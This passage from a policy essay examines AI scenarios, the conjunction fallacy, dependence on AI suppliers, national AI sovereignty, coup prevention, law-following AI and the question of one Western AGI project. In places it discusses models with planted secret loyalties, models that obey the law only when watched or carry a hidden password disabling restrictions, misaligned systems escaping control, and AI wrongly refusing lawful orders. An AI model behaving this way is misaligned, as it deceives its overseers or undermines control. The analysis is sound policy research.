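At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how detail affects forecasts. Most of their 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

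An invasion and a suspension of relations can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both events includes the suspension. But the geometric mean of people's estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, called this error the conjunction fallacy. An invasion would be a good reason to suspend relations, and people seem to let the strength of that connection influence their estimate of how likely the whole story is.

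AI scenarios often link many events together. In *AI 2027*, a leak leads to government oversight, which leads to a vote on whether to slow down. Each event makes the next one easier to believe, but each also lowers the chance that the whole sequence happens. Naming the actors lowers that chance further. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky interrupts an imaginary forecast of an arms race to ask, "how do you know it will be China?" *AI 2027* would be duller but more likely to come true if it left the rival country unnamed.

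Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make fewer mistakes when they estimate a number of people instead of a percentage. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Although the second group is part of the first, 65% of the students gave it a higher figure. Only 25% did when the question asked how many out of 100 men were in each group.

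A reader can treat a scenario the same way. A story might have eight steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Out of 100 possible futures, 80 are left after the first step, 41 after the fourth and 17 after the eighth.

### Many paths to the same outcome

A defender of scenarios can reply that the details of the story hardly matter, because many paths could lead to the same outcome. A small group might gain control through a secret loyalty, an automated army or a merger that officials approve.

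How much the extra paths raise the overall chance depends on what the paths have in common. The table compares one eight-step path with five such paths, again with an 80% chance for each step.

| Paths to the outcome | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| One path | 17% |
| Five independent paths | 60% |
| Five paths with the same first four steps | 38% |

In the last row, the shared steps have a 41% chance of all happening, so the total can't rise above 41% however many paths somebody adds. Nearly all the paths in the scenarios and papers depend on AI that can do most skilled work, and many depend on one developer being well ahead. Good evidence against either assumption would weaken many paths at once.

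The Istanbul experiment partly supports the defender too. It shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. The analysts who gave the lower figure may not have thought of Poland. A story that mentions an overlooked cause can correct an estimate that was too low.

Sceptics can also misuse the multiplication by splitting one step into two. If a step has an 80% chance and they give each half an 80% chance as well, the step's probability falls to 64%. Each half would need a chance of about 89% to keep the total at 80%. So a long list of steps is not in itself a reason to think an outcome unlikely.

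### Do the analytical papers pass the same test?

Analytical papers also describe chains of events that have not happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a strict standard for them. In a typical path to catastrophe, a harmful process has to begin, spread widely, survive attempts to stop it and leave no realistic chance of recovery. The standard requires separate evidence for each step, because evidence that a process could begin doesn't show that nobody could stop it. The paper deliberately gives no estimate of the probability of extinction.

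Evidence supports only parts of Forethought's account of coups. Small forces have seized states before, and researchers have trained models with a simple secret loyalty. But nobody has shown that such a loyalty could pass undetected through several generations of models, or that an army would hand its weapons to those models. Kulveit and colleagues can cite oil states as evidence that rulers neglect people they don't need, though that evidence is disputed. Their argument also assumes that AI will replace most human work, which no historical parallel can establish.

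Papers do have two advantages over scenarios. They leave out names and dates that the argument doesn't need, so their claims are less specific and, other things being equal, more likely to be true. They also usually state their assumptions openly, so a critic can attack one without separating it from a plot.

A general claim is hard to test. Lifland and Kokotajlo could compare *AI 2027* with what happened in 2025 and conclude that they had expected progress to be too fast. Nobody can make the same comparison for a claim that people will gradually lose influence, because it sets no date for that loss. A paper that makes such a claim may look more cautious than a scenario mainly because it makes fewer predictions that could fail.

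Agreement between papers and scenarios is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same small community writes and reads both and may make the same mistakes in each. Forethought's report on coups contains a short story about a character named Nathan Reeves, and Kastner's scenario takes its fictional company from *AI 2027*.

### What *WarGames* did to US policy

A story can affect what governments do even if it proves nothing. President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on its opening weekend, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). At a White House meeting a few days later, on 8 June 1983, he asked whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later, he was told that the problem was "much worse than you think". Members of Congress watched clips from the film at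 hearings, and New America credits it with a major change in the Pentagon's computer security and with an anti-hacking law that later became the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The account of Reagan's question comes from one book, Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, so the articles that repeat it don't confirm one another. In a talk summarised by the Modern War Institute, Kaplan also traced a presidential directive on computer security to the film. A draft of that directive in the CIA's files, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), complicates this account. According to a note attached to it, a working group first met on 29 August 1983 to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The new draft added computers, which the note describes as a significant change.

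The group met less than three months after Reagan's question, which fits Kaplan's account. But neither the draft nor the final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), mentions the film. The reasons the directive gives for the policy are the rapid spread of microelectronics, the merging of computers with telecommunications, and the threat from foreign intelligence services. The film probably helped put computers on the agenda, but officials had other good reasons to act.

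Officials also responded to only part of the film. The directive deals with interception and break-ins but does not address replacing reluctant missile officers with a computer. A vivid story can draw attention to one real problem while a less familiar one in the same story goes unnoticed.

Science fiction also contributed to a much more expensive policy. The novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle led a group that advised Reagan on space. New America reports that he used language from the group's papers in the 1983 speech that launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from orbit. The government spent billions on it and achieved very little. Asimov was among the critics who considered it technically impossible.

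Fiction's effect on public opinion is harder to measure. In a survey of the British public published in 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked about eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only one, that AI would make life easier, excited people more than it worried them. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Films may well have encouraged that belief, but the survey did not measure where people got it.

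### How 272 experts ranked the risk

Specialists also take the concentration of power seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

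"Power centralisation" came fourth for expected severity, scoring 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49. On average, experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

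The 18% covers more than the risk of a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralisation to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide. A wave of job losses that made a few companies richer might qualify, though it would fall far short of the extreme concentration that Stead and Hobbs define. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask whether the power would come from a single dominant system.

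The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some had nominated themselves, and the panel rated severity only for risks its members knew well. Saeri and colleagues note that in long-range forecasting, specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. The 12% to 25% confidence interval around the 18% estimate reflects disagreement within the panel and doesn't correct for any bias its members shared.

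The survey ended before the export order and the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, so neither could have affected the answers. *AI 2027* and Forethought's paper on coups had come out months earlier, and many of the experts had probably read at least one of them. Their ranking is useful evidence of how seriously specialists take the danger, but it isn't an independent check on the arguments that may have persuaded them.

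## What would reduce the dependence, and at what cost?

The experts in that survey thought practical precautions could make a catastrophe from power centralisation less likely. The precautions that help depend on how someone might use the power. A second supplier protects a hospital that loses access to its model overnight, but does little for voters whose chatbot quietly favours one candidate. Most remedies cost money or reduce performance, and some make another danger worse. For example, giving more organisations a powerful hacking model makes a coup harder but ordinary crime easier.

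### Keeping a replacement ready

A company can prepare for a cut-off by keeping another way to do the work. Shelby classifies a bank's AI systems partly by how easily the bank could carry on without them. If a chatbot answers customers, the bank can go back to its call centre, provided it still employs enough people there. But a bank has no fallback if it replaced its rule-based payment checks with an AI model and scrapped the rules. Shelby calls this kind of dependency "irreducible" and suggests the bank could keep an up-to-date set of rules in reserve.

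The bank with the chatbot could easily end up in the same position, because much of the saving from a chatbot comes from employing fewer people. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The staff also need regular practice working without the chatbot, which takes up some of the time it was supposed to save.

Companies can also make it easier to change models. Shelby recommends a software layer between a company's own programs and the model, so that engineers can replace the model without rewriting everything. A company that may need to switch suppliers should also avoid features that only one supplier offers, even though those features may be why it chose that supplier.

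Whether a fallback is worth the money depends on how likely a long cut-off is. In the earlier example of a system worth 100 units a day, having a substitute ready after a week saved the user 15,570 units over a 180-day cut-off. If such a cut-off has a 5% chance each year, the fallback saves an average of about 780 units a year, or 2% of the system's yearly value. For an 18-day cut-off like the one in June 2026, with the same 5% chance, it saves about 50 units a year, or 0.1%.

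On these numbers, many companies could reasonably decide not to pay for a fallback. But the calculation leaves out harm to other people and the supplier's bargaining power, which a fallback reduces even if no cut-off ever happens. When a hospital loses its AI system, some of the harm falls on its patients, so a regulator may have good reason to require a fallback that the hospital wouldn't buy for itself.

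### What a country can afford

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski set out a layered strategy for countries without frontier developers. They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers and keep an open-weight model as a fallback, ideally run in domestic data centres. They recommend that organisations store the model's parameters themselves, because a government can close a hosting service as easily as it can restrict the original supplier. They also advise organisations to regularly test switching between systems for security-critical work and to seek contracts that promise notice before a service is withdrawn.

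The two suppliers should preferably come from different countries. In practice, that means one from the United States and one from China. But many Western ministries would refuse to send sensitive documents to a Chinese company. They could avoid that problem by running an open-weight Chinese model on their own computers, but this takes a lot of equipment. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3.

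Woodward and Rogoyski estimate what it would cost a state with little or no AI capability of its own to gain some independence.

| What a state can buy | Rough cost | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres at home that run open-weight or licensed models for essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| National control of data, and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
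| An open-weight model adapted to a national language | Under $10 million per model | Local needs that the market neglects |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Judging and operating models |

Training a frontier model is far more expensive. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as the working unit in 2026, costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power, compared with about 5 for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. They conclude that no country outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to an independent frontier model. For countries starting with little, they argue, trying to build one would take money from more useful defences.

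However, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years a state needs only an eighth as much. A determined government could therefore build a model that matches last year's. That would be good enough to sort security alerts or review code, but it might not be able to defend a network against someone using this year's model.

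Even a country with its own national data centre remains partly dependent on others. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of sovereign AI projects in which about 70% had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country may stop relying on an American cloud company but still depend on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski also think a poorer state would almost certainly get more protection today by spending on basic security, such as software updates and password controls, than by training models.

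Most countries can stay at the frontier only if they keep their access to the best foreign models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access like those for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier country breaks its promise. An American president could still break such a guarantee in a crisis, so it is less reliable than a model stored domestically.

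A country is more likely to get such a guarantee, and the United States is more likely to keep it, if the United States needs something from that country. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, which leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes many of the chips. In Emerson's terms, the weaker party makes itself more valuable to the stronger one. Countries with less to offer can bargain together or share a data centre. But threatening to withhold chipmaking machines would also hurt the country that sells them.

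### Making a slant easier to find and punish

Having alternative suppliers protects users from being steered by a model only if the users notice the steering, so somebody has to check whether models follow their published rules. Forethought recommends that several independent groups do this, and that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. Developers would lose some secrecy, and any auditor with access to a model's parameters could leak them.

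Logs can record who changed a model or its instructions, and when. Someone changed Grok's system prompt in May 2025 without xAI's approval, and a log that no single employee could edit would make it easier to identify the person responsible. But logs of users' conversations would also give a company or government a detailed record of what people ask in private. Logging only changes to the model or its instructions would avoid most of that danger, but it would give less information about how the changes affected users.

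For personal agents, von Thun wants laws that make it easy to switch between services, ban invasive surveillance and require agents to act in their users' interests. He would also use competition law to stop large companies from favouring their own agents. A duty to the user would target steering like that in the e-book experiment, where a chatbot secretly promoted sponsored books. The duty would be hard to enforce without audits, and companies that fund a free agent through hidden promotion might start charging for it. Rules that open email and bank accounts to competing agents would also give more companies access to them.

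*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people who produce training data, such as journalists and researchers, gain leverage over AI companies by negotiating as groups. They could ask for payment, reports on how the companies use their work, or limits on certain uses. Vincent, Prewitt and Li doubt that open models alone will spread power, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because people need capital to profit from open ones.

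Collective bargaining would work best for new information that developers can't easily get elsewhere, such as current reporting or scientific data. It would do less for writers whose old work is already in the training data. High licence fees could also help the richest developers, since smaller competitors might not be able to pay them.

### Making a coup harder

To prevent AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends ensuring that no small group controls all the best AI. Developers would share their capabilities with several independent organisations, and train the models that do AI research to refuse to plant secret loyalties. Their security would have to work even against senior executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

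A government could also use different suppliers for different branches. If the president's office and Congress relied on different models, a secret loyalty in one would not automatically compromise both. But this would require more contracts and give more companies access to sensitive information, and a foreign spy might infiltrate any of them.

Sharing capabilities has a similar drawback. Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access to its hacking model Mythos in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). This gives more defenders a chance to repair their software and makes it harder for one group to monopolise the model, but it also creates 150 more places where someone could steal or misuse access.

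Forethought admits that a leader who is already gaining power could abolish many of these safeguards. It expects some to survive because no single person can remove them. Others might stop a leader from getting a clear opportunity to seize power. Safeguards are easier to adopt before anyone knows who would benefit from a coup, because each politician then has reason to fear that a rival will stage one.

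### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments use AI agents that serve their superiors loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever doing so helped the person they served. The risk of prison can deter human officials from obeying illegal orders but would not deter an AI system, so a government staffed by henchmen would lose one of the main checks on its leaders.

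*Law-Following AI* gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his rights. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under the relevant law. The state might be immune as well, which would leave him with no remedy.

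The proposal for law-following AI would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this combination the proposal's central innovation. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress fund government AI agents only if they pass a test of whether they obey the law. The test would cover a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, because requiring perfect obedience to every regulation would be impractical.

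O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer the law to ethical rules that a company chooses, because elected legislators make the law and courts can settle disputes about it. A company's values are also much easier to dismiss as political bias. But laws can be unjust, and an AI system that follows the law will help a government enforce them. In a country where the ruler has captured parliament and the courts, nearly everything he orders may be legal.

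Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will obey the law, as O'Keefe and his co-authors accept. A model might obey only when someone is likely to be watching, or it might have a hidden password that turns the restriction off. A test before deployment would still catch a model that openly obeys illegal orders, which is the kind a head of state would find easiest to justify.

### Would a lawful commander trust it?

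An AI system that can refuse orders is a better safeguard against a coup but less dependable for a lawful commander. Suppose a military system receives 100,000 orders a year, of which 10 are illegal. If it refuses 99% of the illegal orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones, it will refuse about 10 illegal orders and 100 lawful ones. About ten out of every eleven refusals would be mistakes, and one of those mistakes might happen during a missile attack.

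A narrower rule would cause fewer mistakes. Suppose only 1,000 of the orders involve force or surveillance inside the country, including all 10 illegal ones. If the system checks only those, it will wrongly refuse about one lawful order a year. That might be acceptable in return for protection against a coup, but the rule would not help prevent an illegal attack abroad.

President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), focuses mainly on dependability. It requires military and intelligence agencies to use AI that they can steer and control, and to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*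 (2026) warns suppliers that agencies must end contracts with companies whose pattern of conduct conflicts with the policy.

The memorandum also requires these systems to operate within the law, and defines the chain of command as authority used "to accomplish a lawful objective". This wording leaves room for AI that refuses illegal orders, but the memorandum doesn't require such refusals, and a company that added them on its own initiative could lose its contracts. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

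It therefore matters a lot who decides what the AI will refuse. If Congress makes the rules and the military tests the systems against them, commanders know in advance what a system won't do, and no private company has a veto. This answers much of the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic. A president might still claim the sole right to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments against that claim, but they list the issue among the questions that need more work.

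### One AI project or many?

Some people want the United States or its allies to merge their leading AI developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers how this would affect competition, security and the distribution of power. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

A merger would remove most of the pressure on Western companies to cut corners in order to beat one another. But China might respond by merging its own developers and speeding up. A single project could have better security because it would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it became very large, spies would have more employees to try to recruit.

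Forethought thinks the effect on the concentration of power is easier to predict. A single project would have no Western rival to expose its misconduct and less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would probably also work more closely with the government. Officials could require it to license its models widely and accept outside checks, but they could later drop those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep attracting customers. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, and it says no one should be very confident that centralisation would be good.

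The best argument for merging is that every additional project creates another chance of disaster. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of building a misaligned system that escapes control. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%. If they are racing, the risk from each may be higher too. A single project could stop when it found a problem, without a domestic competitor overtaking it. Merging might also slow progress through bureaucracy, an advantage to anyone who wants more time for safety research.

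The 23% figure holds only if the projects fail independently. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the models' chances of misalignment are probably correlated. If all five projects succeeded or failed together, five would be no riskier than one. The argument that more projects add risk is stronger for theft and misuse, because a criminal needs only one developer with poor security. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, everyone's safety might depend on the least careful developer.

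Governments can reduce some of these risks without a merger, for example by setting the same security standards for every developer. They would also find it easier to merge several companies later than to break up a single project that controls the most powerful AI and has allies throughout the government. This is a good reason to keep the companies separate while competitors are only weeks or months behind the leader. The case for a merger would be stronger if the companies proved unable to prevent the theft of dangerous models.

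A project to develop AGI run by several countries might keep power from concentrating in one government. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* discusses the advantages and disadvantages of such a project and includes a draft treaty. The members would still have to agree on who could use the resulting model and who could order it to stop.

### What the rules cover so far

Few of the rules in place by December 2026 deal with dependence. The clearest exception is Trump's memorandum of 5 June, which criticised "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. It protects the American government from being cut off by a supplier, but a week after Trump signed it, his government issued the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

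The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage the risks of relying on outside technology, including AI, and puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight. Britain has similar rules. Shelby contrasts these rules with the EU's AI Act, which mainly concerns whether a system is safe, fair and transparent. A bank could fully comply with the AI Act and still be unable to operate if its only AI supplier withdrew the model.

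| Measure | Status | Does it address dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| US national security memorandum | In force since June 2026 | Yes, for military and intelligence agencies |
| EU's DORA | Applies since January 2025 | Yes, for financial firms |
| UK rules on resilience and critical suppliers | In force | Yes, for financial firms |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, with high-risk rules due in December 2027 and August 2028 | Hardly, though it bans some kinds of manipulation |
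| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, it concerns the safety of frontier models |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | No, it concerns companies' internal controls and audits |

State AI laws may not last. In March 2026, the White House proposed a federal framework that would override them, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Congress had not enacted the framework when AGORA collected the document in July.

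Under the accord in the table, six large technology companies agreed to have an external auditor and a board committee on AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce the accord. An auditor might find a hidden loyalty or a deliberate slant, but only if the company gives enough access and asks for that kind of test.

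Outside evaluators already see some models before release. In May 2026, several leading developers agreed to give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access, according to the accounting firm EY. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the executive order of 2 June encouraged developers to give early access to some operators of critical infrastructure too. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

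These arrangements may reveal that a model is dangerous, but they also give officials more influence over who gets a new model first. It is hard to judge how officials might use that influence unless the rules are public. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the still-confidential framework behind the June order. Foreign customers need the same information to judge whether they might lose access again.

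Congress has also asked the Pentagon to plan further ahead. The 2026 defence law created an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose work includes ways to override AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. Its report is due by 31 January 2027. None of the measures in the table would require an American hospital to keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system.
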